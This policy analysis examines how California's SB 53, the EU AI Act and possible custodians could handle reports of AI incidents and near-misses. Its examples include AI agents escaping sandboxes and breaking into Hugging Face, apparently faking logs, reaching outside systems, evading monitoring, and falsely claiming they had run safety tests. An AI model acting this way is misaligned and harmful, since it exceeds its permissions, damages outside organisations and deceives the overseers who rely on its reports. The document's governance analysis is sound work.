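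Requiring several elements can be reasonable. Legislators add conditions to keep trivial events out, and a category for deception alone would cover a great many events. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. But some conditions are much easier to check than others. Logs can usually show whether an agent entered another company's computers, while deciding whether its behaviour demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe may take months of argument.

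### California's answer

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the faked logs were not yet being discussed publicly.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the result to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a reasonable concern, because Cal OES would learn little about AI from a report that a criminal had broken into an AI company's payroll system. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned California against over-inclusive criteria.

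The Hugging Face breach was different, though, because the AI company's own models broke in. A legislature could cover such break-ins and still leave out the payroll theft by limiting the duty to cases where the developer's model gains the unauthorised access. The defence is therefore a good argument against a broad cybersecurity duty, but a weaker one against adding break-ins by a developer's own models to the list.

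The law's narrowness also makes compliance hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If almost nothing has to be reported, a lack of reports doesn't show whether companies are complying.

Lowering the threshold would not have been enough to inform the state. OpenAI's voluntary account already went further than the short report that SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know in July:

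- how hard the sandbox was to escape, and what instructions and incentives the agents had;
- how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and to warn those affected;
- whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company;
- when it planned to restart testing, and with what safeguards.

They recommend letting agencies set the content of reports by regulation and investigate after a serious event. California has had to pursue the matter by other means, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

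### The EU's response

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by 31 July the European Commission was in talks with both companies. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

The AI Office found the companies' disclosures inadequate. In October, after its enforcement powers had begun, it sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said publicly that the office had sent such requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the recipients. The Commission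 later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, as did Fischer and Presta, but the Commission had not formally opened one. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could start that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

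Even at this early stage, the AI Office has considerable leverage. A company that gives an incomplete or misleading answer can be fined, and if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the information request as the foundation of the enforcement system. A request lets the office seek the kind of detail Arnold and Llerena wanted without first proving that the event was a serious incident.

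### Whether EU law required the report

The dispute is partly about whether the AI Act applied to the test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. Küsters likewise concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

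A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted that the Act does not apply during testing but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The breach would qualify because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The position makes sense as policy, since the harm to a victim is the same whether or not the model was on sale. It is less secure as a reading of the Act, because the exemption depends on what the developer was doing with the model, while the official's test depends on where the damage occurred.

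Two arguments are closer to the Act's text. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, so its provider already had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI could answer that it was running a special version with the filters off, alongside a model that was not on sale. The other argument relies on the Act's exception for real-world testing, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, observed that it is unclear how that exception applies to a supposedly contained test that reaches real systems.

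If the Act did apply, the breach still had to be a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think it arguably was not, because it caused none of the harms listed in Article 3(49). No one died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Arguing that the breach damaged property or violated data-protection rights would require evidence of serious loss or exposed personal data, and no such evidence is public. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the list's terms are undefined or vague.

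Those who think the report was compulsory can cite the Commission's non-binding guidelines on cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but future ones may not be.

OpenAI's decision to report does not settle whether the breach was a serious incident, because a company may report out of caution. Euractiv found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on its agents' activity at RubyGems, an online software registry, and suggested that the company was interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. Formal proceedings might not settle the question either. Stanciuc says the case could be about whether the companies failed to assess risks during internal research, and the Commission could decide that without ruling on whether the breach was a serious incident.

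On the present text, the argument that OpenAI had to report seems weaker than the argument that it should have had to.

### Four places to draw the line

A law can require a report when an AI system does harm, when it breaks through a safeguard, when it shows a dangerous capability, or when the event would teach outsiders something new about risk. The Hugging Face breach alone cannot show how these thresholds differ, because it meets three of the four. The table below adds four other events:

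- Another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed this the day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face breach.
- An Anthropic model filed incomplete visa applications on a live government website.
- OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on it.
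- A doctor relies on an AI system's misreading of a scan, and the patient ends up in hospital.

| Event | Harm done | Safeguard broken | Capability shown | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Not in California; disputed in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Escape to GitHub | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, at least the first time |
| Visa applications | No | Doubtful | No | Yes, at least the first time |
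| Astra's test result | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misread scan | Yes, under the EU's draft guidance | No | No | Only if the fault is new |

*Harm done.* Regulators can usually verify harm, but whether an event qualifies depends on which harms count. The OECD's monitor classified the Hugging Face breach as an incident because it treated the compromised systems as a disruption, while the state laws require much more. A low harm threshold brings in many routine failures that teach little about AI, while a high one misses every dangerous event that happens to end well. Arnold and Llerena add that a high threshold mostly brings in disasters the government would have heard about anyway. A harm threshold can also miss harm that builds up gradually. An article in Tech Policy Press criticised the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system fails once, when several systems can interact and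 cause damage over many events.

The "safeguard broken" threshold fits the Hugging Face breach best, since the agents got through both OpenAI's barriers and the victim's. Whether an incident counts doesn't depend on luck, and a company can often decide within days. But the threshold catches too many minor failures inside the company, such as an agent that opens a forbidden folder and does nothing with it. It also misses events like the visa applications, where there may have been no barrier to break. And it could reward carelessness, because a developer that builds fewer barriers has fewer breaches to report. Counting only break-ins at other organisations avoids that problem, since the developer does not control their defences.

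A threshold based on demonstrated capability would cover the attack because the agents planned and carried out a long operation without human direction, which is important to know whether or not Hugging Face's defences held. It would also cover the same attack on a dummy target inside the sandbox, so it would collect too many successful test results, and more with each new generation of models. It would miss failures that require no special skill, including some that could kill people, such as an agent entering the wrong command at a water utility. It may also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or not at all.

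*Information value.* Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how likely an event is to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest three signs of this: the event was unexpected, it showed advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or it exposed a failure of safety or security. Any one is enough, and the Hugging Face breach shows all three, so it could have been reported even with facts about deception missing.

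The threshold would be difficult to apply because the developer would have to judge what other people do not know. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that she had worked at the company on the problem of models cheating their way through its infrastructure. An OpenAI lawyer could have cited that work to call the breach foreseeable, even though it surprised almost everyone else. A cautious company might instead report every oddity. The threshold also misses familiar events whose frequency matters. Fifty escapes would be alarming even if the fiftieth taught nothing new. Arnold and Llerena would address these problems by letting an agency revise the list of reportable events as knowledge improves. Companies would then apply a published list, and the agency would judge how informative events are.

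### OpenAI's proposal for SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The proposal defines a serious incident as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

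This safeguard threshold protects outsiders and would cover the Hugging Face breach. The word "could" may also bring in some near-misses. SB 53 already covers models in internal use, so the reference to training and evaluation matters less for reporting than it appears to. The breach fell outside the law mainly because the law's list of incidents did not include it.

The definition is still too closely tailored to the event that prompted it. An incident must meet both of its conditions, so an agent that broke into a hospital's control system and shut it down without reading anything confidential might not qualify. An agent that took over a public website to store its messages might not either.

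Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the added costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura's objection applies mainly to the monitoring and security duties, since a short report costs little once a company knows what happened.

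OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and California's definition was still narrow at the end of November.

A better amendment would keep the existing harm categories and add one for any unauthorised access that a developer's model gains to another organisation's systems. Any one of these categories would be enough to require a report. The developer would send a brief notice first and the details once it had contained the incident. Arnold and Llerena recommend this sequence where rapid reporting would interfere with the response. The extra workload is uncertain. The break-ins that became public in summer 2026 affected perhaps ten outside organisations, but the EU's scientific advisers have raised concerns that many incidents go unreported.

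This category would still leave out the escape to GitHub and probably the visa applications. Requiring companies to report every such event under their own names would bring back the large number of minor reports that Cal OES wants to avoid, so these events belong in the confidential tier.

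## Collecting near-misses: voluntary, compulsory or periodic

An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub without hurting anyone, and probably no AI law required the company to tell an authority. A legislature can invite reports of such near-misses, require a report on each one, or require a regular summary of them all. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

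### Voluntary reports

The main advantage of voluntary, confidential reports is candour. An engineer who ran a test may know that a colleague switched off a network rule the week before to save time. She is unlikely to put that in a report to a regulator, and the company's lawyers would probably take it out if she did.

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, David Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a voluntary national hub for reporting AI incidents. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, so that busy or nervous people could still submit a report. The hub would also accept reports of hazards, so a developer could report a weakness before anything had happened. Robusto also wanted legal protection against retaliation, because an employer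 might guess who wrote a confidential report.

Robusto's hub would be voluntary even for serious harms, so it would need a mandatory tier beside it. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* comes closer to a two-tier regime. It would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but keep reporting voluntary for near-misses and operational failures.

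Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. Wei and Heim report that NASA's aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has found hazards that no other source revealed. The US railway regulator then set up a similar programme, also with NASA as the recipient, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. The number of companies may understate how many workers the programme covered, but the result is still discouraging for AI, because most railway companies stayed out even though they had the same trusted recipient as the airlines. Aviation also runs some of its voluntary programmes with trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

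The AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have voluntarily agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much they share.

### Compulsory reports

In a September 2026 brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses. Kara's evidence is that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and AI developers that chose to disclose them, rather than through the reporting laws that several jurisdictions already had.

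A voluntary scheme would let developers decide what to report, and they have most reason to withhold their most embarrassing failures. It can also put honest companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. If one developer reports 30 escapes and its competitor reports none, the first looks more dangerous, although it may just have better monitoring. Requiring both to report would reduce that disadvantage.

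Kara would apply the duty to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes companies using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A duty that began at release would miss this period, when the developer knows least about how the model behaves.

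Two of Kara's other recommendations would make near-misses harder to conceal. Developers would have to preserve specified data, so an investigator could look for events that a company had not reported. They would also need more reliable ways to show whose agent did what, which would help a company that finds an unknown agent in its systems. Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious near-misses.

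The duty would need precise wording too. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers exploited unclear rules about which defect documents they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed or that the problems affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the same problems the regulator had identified. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. "Near-miss" is a vaguer term than "data breach", so companies would have more room to argue that an event didn't need to be reported.

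The two sides can be partly reconciled, because a law can require a report without punishing the event. According to Wei and Heim, safety researchers agree that nobody should punish people for reporting their own near-misses, since no harm followed. A legislature could fine a company for hiding a near-miss without ever fining it for having one. Kara's brief goes some way towards this by recommending pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports. But a voluntary channel would still be needed, because a legal duty can't make a report informative, and a company could comply with three accurate sentences that help nobody.

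### Periodic reports

A legislature could also let developers report near-misses on a schedule. Arnold and Llerena find periodic reporting increasingly attractive as regulators turn their attention to unreleased models. The police may need to hear about a few severe incidents immediately, but many other events, including in their view the Hugging Face breach, could wait while the company's engineers contain the problem. They cite an argument from METR that periodic reporting saves time and removes an incentive to rush assessments before a release. A company has less reason to rush a quarterly assessment because no product launch depends on finishing it.

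Arnold and Llerena would also allow companies to anonymise and combine their reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for having looked for problems. They were thinking mainly of risk assessments of unreleased models, but the same reasoning applies to near-misses.

Regular totals can also show whether near-misses are becoming less frequent, if companies report how much they use their agents. If a developer had 12 escapes in 3 million agent runs in spring and 12 in 12 million runs in summer, the rate fell from four per million to one per million. Voluntary reports can't show this, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

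Periodic reports are slow and lack detail. If an agent finds a way out of a widely used sandbox on 2 January, a developer that reports quarterly might not disclose it until the end of March, and other developers' agents could escape the same way in the meantime. An engineer also can't work out what to fix from a line that gives the number of sandbox escapes as 12. And a developer that monitors its agents less will count fewer escapes, so the rules would have to set a minimum standard of monitoring.

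### What SB 53 already collects

California already has a form of periodic reporting. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must provide a confidential way to submit these summaries and limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

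The summaries cover risk assessments, however, and the law doesn't say what they must contain. A developer could conclude that the risk from internal use was low and leave out occasions on which an agent got around its monitoring. It would break the law only if the omission made its statements about catastrophic risk materially misleading. Cal OES could ask developers to include a count of such events, though SB 53 would not oblige them to provide one.

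SB 53 also provides for voluntary reports. It encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below its computing threshold, and it lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. These provisions widen the range of models and reporters, but the event must still be a critical safety incident, so a near-miss qualifies only if it fits the deception category.

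The rules for employees come closest to a near-miss channel, because an employee can report a danger before it causes harm. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, they can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

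LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* shows that few near-misses would meet this standard. The danger has to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so a risk of 49 deaths apparently isn't enough. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to a single person. All employees in California can report violations of SB 53 itself, but a near-miss usually isn't a violation.

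Contractors have no protection, although frontier companies often hire them to run safety evaluations and to attack models in search of weaknesses. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible for protection. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, one hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53, though the employee can also sue for damages.

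An engineer who noticed the 20 incomplete visa applications at Anthropic would gain little from these rules, because the applications don't threaten 50 lives. If she reported them anyway, her report would go to the attorney general, who sues companies under SB 53.

### What companies and employees can see

The developer holds the logs for all the agents it runs, so only the developer can say how often something happens. An employee is more likely to know why it happened, including who approved the test or which earlier warning nobody followed up. Employees may also know which events the company decided not to report.

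Automated monitoring can't replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that monitoring systems can produce so many alerts that checking them becomes a burden.

Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes at the US aviation regulator for different kinds of workers, including pilots, dispatchers and technicians. Including an extra group can add both reports and detail. In a study they cite of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and gave further details on another 7% that had already come from elsewhere.

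A developer may see very little of how an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, is used after release, because anyone can run it on their own computers and the developer never gets the logs. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model, and that infrastructure should make reporting cheaper. Few users would think to fill the gap by writing to the government. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Businesses that sell AI agents therefore need a way to report too.

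### How many reports to expect

The volume of near-misses could decide which of these designs is practical. The two figures that Wei and Heim take from medicine would help to estimate it, but they differ by a factor of up to about 65. The hospital study found about 4.6 harmless incidents for each harmful one, while the other estimate is up to 300 near-misses for each harm event.

The 300 comes from a 2001 review of patient safety, probably from Wald and Shojania's chapter, *Incident Reporting*. The number looks older. In the 1930s the industrial safety writer H. W. Heinrich proposed that 300 near-misses and 29 minor injuries occur for every major injury. People often call this ratio a law, but *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian intensive care guidelines, notes that it was only an estimate. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* describes objections by the safety specialist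 Fred Manuele, who found that Heinrich had revised the ratio in later editions without explaining why. The medical figure may have a separate origin, but the match suggests that it came from Heinrich.

If the figure does come from Heinrich, "300 times as often as harm events" misstates it. Heinrich's 300 near-misses correspond to one *major* injury but 30 injuries of all kinds, so near-misses are only ten times as common as injuries.

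Other estimates vary just as much. Mueller's *What is Near-Miss Reporting?* says that near-misses are 10 to 100 times as common as actual events. *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* quotes a ratio of about 7,700 near-misses to every serious medical accident. These ratios are only partly comparable, because serious accidents are much rarer than harms of any kind.

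Actual reports often show the opposite pattern, evidently because staff report harm more readily than near-misses. Mueller's organisation has received more than five million reports, and only 15% of them were about near-misses. In *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, near-misses made up 26.3% of reports and incidents that reached patients made up 72.6%.

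A ratio also doesn't show whether near-misses are worth studying. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) separates Heinrich's ratio from the theory's second idea, that minor and severe events have similar causes. The ratio matters for budgeting, but studying minor events helps prevent severe ones only if their causes are similar. If agents that fill in the wrong form and agents that attack companies fail for unrelated reasons, collecting many reports of the first failure will do little to prevent the second.

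The workload can be roughly estimated using a narrow and a broad definition of a near-miss. The narrow definition covers only events that could have led to a break-in at another organisation. The break-ins that became public in summer 2026 affected about ten outside organisations, so this estimate assumes ten harm events a year. The broad definition covers any unwanted action by a consumer's AI agent. Matias and Zhang report that Meta's Muse, a system for agents released in September 2026, quickly reached more than four million users. If one user in 1,000 suffers a small loss each year, such as an unwanted purchase, this product alone would account for 4,000 harm events a year.

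Data on hospital incident reports can be used to estimate handling time. A post published by the Society of Hospital Medicine put the work on 30 million reports at 40 million hours, or 80 minutes each. The last row of the table assumes that an analyst works 1,600 hours a year.

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events a year (assumed) | 10 | 4,000 |
| Near-misses at 4.6 per harm event | 46 | About 18,000 |
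| Near-misses at 300 per harm event | 3,000 | 1.2 million |
| Hours at 80 minutes each | About 60 to 4,000 | About 24,000 to 1.6 million |
| Full-time analysts | Less than 1 to 2.5 | 15 to 1,000 |

The top of the broad range, 1.2 million reports a year, is about the number of patient safety reports that a national health service receives. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center* gives a figure of about 100,000 a month for England and Wales.

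Eighty minutes is probably too little time to review an AI agent near-miss, since an analyst may have to read thousands of logged actions and interview the engineers. If each report took 40 hours, even the narrow definition would require between one and 75 analysts. The ten harm events are also a weak starting point because they come from one summer and include only break-ins that became public.

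These figures assume that people report every near-miss, which they won't do voluntarily. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed 2,200 operating room nurses in China. Of these, 1,551 had seen at least one near-miss in the past year, but only 30.8% of those who had seen one had formally reported one. The survey recorded the numbers in ranges, and taking the middle of each range gives roughly 6,500 sightings and 1,260 reports, or about one report for every five sightings. Some nurses probably saw the same event, so the true share of near-misses reported may be higher. At one in five, the 3,000 near-misses in the narrow case would produce 600 reports, which would need 15 analysts at 40 hours per report.

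More reports wouldn't necessarily produce more learning. The Society of Hospital Medicine post says that most of the work on hospital reports yields no useful insights. It quotes the patient safety researcher Kaveh Shojania, who argues that the system should simply record many common events rather than investigate each one.

A sensible design would therefore use all three methods for different events. Companies would have to report each near-miss that met the narrow definition, without any penalty for the event itself. They would report routine failures as quarterly counts. Employees, contractors and outside evaluators could send a confidential account of anything they thought mattered, including events the company had left out. No AI regime has tried this combination, so the case for it rests on experience in other industries and on estimates like those above. If the number of near-misses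 were close to the top of the range estimated under the narrow definition, the custodian would have to limit its investigations to a sample.

Rules on repeated failures would also reduce the load. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For near-misses, the practical answer is for the developer to send one report stating the number of occurrences. If the same fault led 500 copies of an agent to try the same thing, analysts would have one cause to investigate and would still know how common it was.

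### A definition for AI agents

Almost any mistake *could* have caused harm in some circumstances, so a usable definition has to be narrower than that. The World Health Organization's guidelines, as quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, warn that a scheme that asks for all errors may receive an overwhelming number. For AI agents, a near-miss could be an event in testing, internal use or public use that meets three conditions:

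- the agent did something outside its instructions or permissions;
- it got past at least one safeguard, or it reached a system outside its assigned task;
- no harm followed, but a small change in the circumstances could have led to an injury, a disruption of another organisation's work, or a financial loss above a fixed sum.

A developer can usually check the first two conditions in its logs. The last one requires judgement, so a developer should have to report if it reasonably believes the condition is met. The visa applications would qualify because the model reached a system outside its task, even though it may not have broken through any barrier.

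Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the sandbox in the water utility example had blocked the agent when it tried to connect to the real control panel. The agent would have exceeded its instructions, but the attempt would belong in the quarterly count because the first safeguard worked. If the first safeguard had failed and a second had stopped the agent, the event would be a near-miss.

Bloomberg Government describes an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. The user lost a little money, so this was a sub-threshold incident. If the user's card had expired and the payment had failed, only luck would have prevented the loss, but the sum would still be too small for the event to count as a near-miss. If the agent had tried to order $200,000 of medical supplies and the payment had failed for the same reason, the company would have to report it.

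A near-miss can also happen without an agent leaving its own environment. Suppose a coding agent is working on software for hospital drug pumps and falsely claims that it has run the safety tests. An automatic check accepts the claim, and an engineer notices the problem the day before the hospital installs the software. The developer would have to report the event because the agent had already got past the automatic check, even if the developer argued that the engineer was also a safeguard and did her job.

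## Choosing who holds the near-miss reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to a NASA newsletter (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

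A developer whose agent escapes a widely used sandbox is in a similar position. In a two-tier regime, the custodian would warn the sandbox's other users, but it can pass on only what people are willing to tell it.

### The aviation model

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first tried to collect near-miss reports itself. Its 1975 programme promised leniency, but it asked pilots to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and many didn't trust it. The FAA later said it had recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from using such a programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore asked NASA, which employed aviation researchers and had no power over pilots, to design and run a replacement. The Aviation Safety Reporting System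 (ASRS) opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA.

Suppose a first officer misunderstands an instruction and taxis across a runway just before another aircraft lands on it. She fills in NASA's form, which takes about half an hour, and gives her name and phone number in a separate section. At least two specialist analysts, often former pilots or controllers, read the report. They look first for urgent hazards, then decide how much more work to do on the report.

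If something is unclear, an analyst phones her to ask, for example, whether the runway sign was lit or exactly what the controller said. Once NASA no longer needs to know who she is, the analysts remove everything that could directly or indirectly identify her, and NASA sends back the section with her name on it, stamped with the date. She can use it to prove that she reported the event if the FAA hears about it from someone else. From then on, staff can retrieve the report only by a number that nobody can trace to her.

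NASA puts the most useful reports in a database that anyone can search. If a report describes an unlit sign, NASA also alerts the airport or the FAA without waiting for the database entry. NASA can't order anyone to fix the sign, so the recipient decides what to do.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received only 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from air traffic controllers. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports.

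Handling this many reports costs little. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, allowed for 126,000 aviation reports a year and put the contract for processing them at about $3 million, or $24 a report. If an hour of an analyst's time costs $100, that pays for about 14 minutes per report. NASA therefore can't study every report in depth, and the scheme depends on analysts quickly picking out the few that need a phone call.

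According to the filing, airlines forward about 85% of the aviation reports to NASA electronically from their own internal schemes, so most reports reach NASA with the employer's knowledge. AI developers could likewise forward entries from their internal incident trackers, without extra work for the engineers who wrote them. Employees would still need a way to report directly, because a company chooses what it forwards.

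NASA holds near-miss reports for the railways too. That scheme costs about the same as the aviation one but was expected to receive only 4,000 reports a year, or $750 per report. Evidently a trusted custodian isn't enough to bring in reports. One likely reason is that an FAA policy protects every pilot, while a railway worker is protected only if her employer has signed an agreement with the rail regulator, and most railways never joined. An AI engineer's protection, like a pilot's, should not depend on whether her company has signed up.

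### Five possible custodians for AI

The table compares five kinds of custodian. Its ratings are judgements, and some would change with a well-written statute.

| Custodian | Trust | Expertise | Legal protection | Funding | Power to make others act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | Low | Fair | Needs limits on its own use of reports | Public money or fees | High |
| Separate unit in the regulator | Low to fair | Fair | Needs the same limits, plus barriers between staff | The regulator's budget | Fairly high |
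| Non-regulatory agency | High if politically independent | Good if it can hire | A statute can provide it | Public money, open to cuts | Advice only |
| Industry body | High among members, low outside | Very good | Weak without a statute | Members' fees | Peer pressure |
| Independent non-profit | Depends on who pays | Good, but small | Weak without a statute | Grants or company fees | Publicity |

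#### The regulator

The AI Office receives reports of serious incidents and can fine the companies that send them. That suits the mandatory tier, but for near-misses it would repeat the arrangement the FAA gave up. Cal OES is a milder case because only the attorney general can sue. But it reviews reports, has taken a public position on whether an event met the threshold, and can forward reports to other state agencies, so a nervous engineer would have little reason to treat it as separate from the enforcers.

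Companies can remain suspicious of an agency that collects their data even when it means to help them. Starks (2026), in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*, reported that the head of the FBI's cyber division thought companies misunderstood what the bureau did with their data. He said the bureau used it to help victims as well as investigations, but a company's lawyer would probably pay more attention to the investigations.

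A federal bill introduced in June would combine the two roles again. According to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), the AI Incident Reporting Act would give certain developers seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department. Reportable events could include a model trying to evade its controls or resist shutdown, which means the department would receive many near-miss reports. The department could also check compliance and impose fines of up to $2 million.

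Some dangers should be reported to a body with the power to act. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers, before deploying a model, to make a formal case that it doesn't threaten national security. They would then have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event that weakened that case. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate, and require other developers to improve their security. NASA has no comparable power over airlines. The proposed regime makes sense for emergencies, such as an agent copying itself across the internet, but it is a poor way to find out which engineer switched off a network rule last month.

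#### A separate unit

A regulator could instead put near-miss reports in a unit with its own staff and database. European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reports in one system, which suggests that strict rules on how reports are used can partly substitute for keeping them separate. New York would be a natural place to try this because the attorney general enforces the RAISE Act in court, while the new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports.

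The arrangement is cheap, and warnings can quickly reach someone who can act on them. Its weakness is that the near-miss unit and the enforcement team answer to the same agency head. After a fatal incident, the agency head would face intense pressure to find out what the unit had known, and people filing reports would expect that from the start. Staff also change jobs, and an analyst who moves to the enforcement team will still remember a developer's worst near-miss.

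#### A non-regulatory agency

For AI, the nearest American equivalent of NASA is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and doesn't fine AI companies. It includes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which assesses new AI models. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

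CAISSI is the best candidate on paper, but it is in poor shape for the job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the story, adds that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Nothing suggests that anyone has misused company data, but a company in a dispute with the White House would hesitate to send CAISSI a near-miss report. CAISSI couldn't reassure that company if an informal request can change whom its staff answer to.

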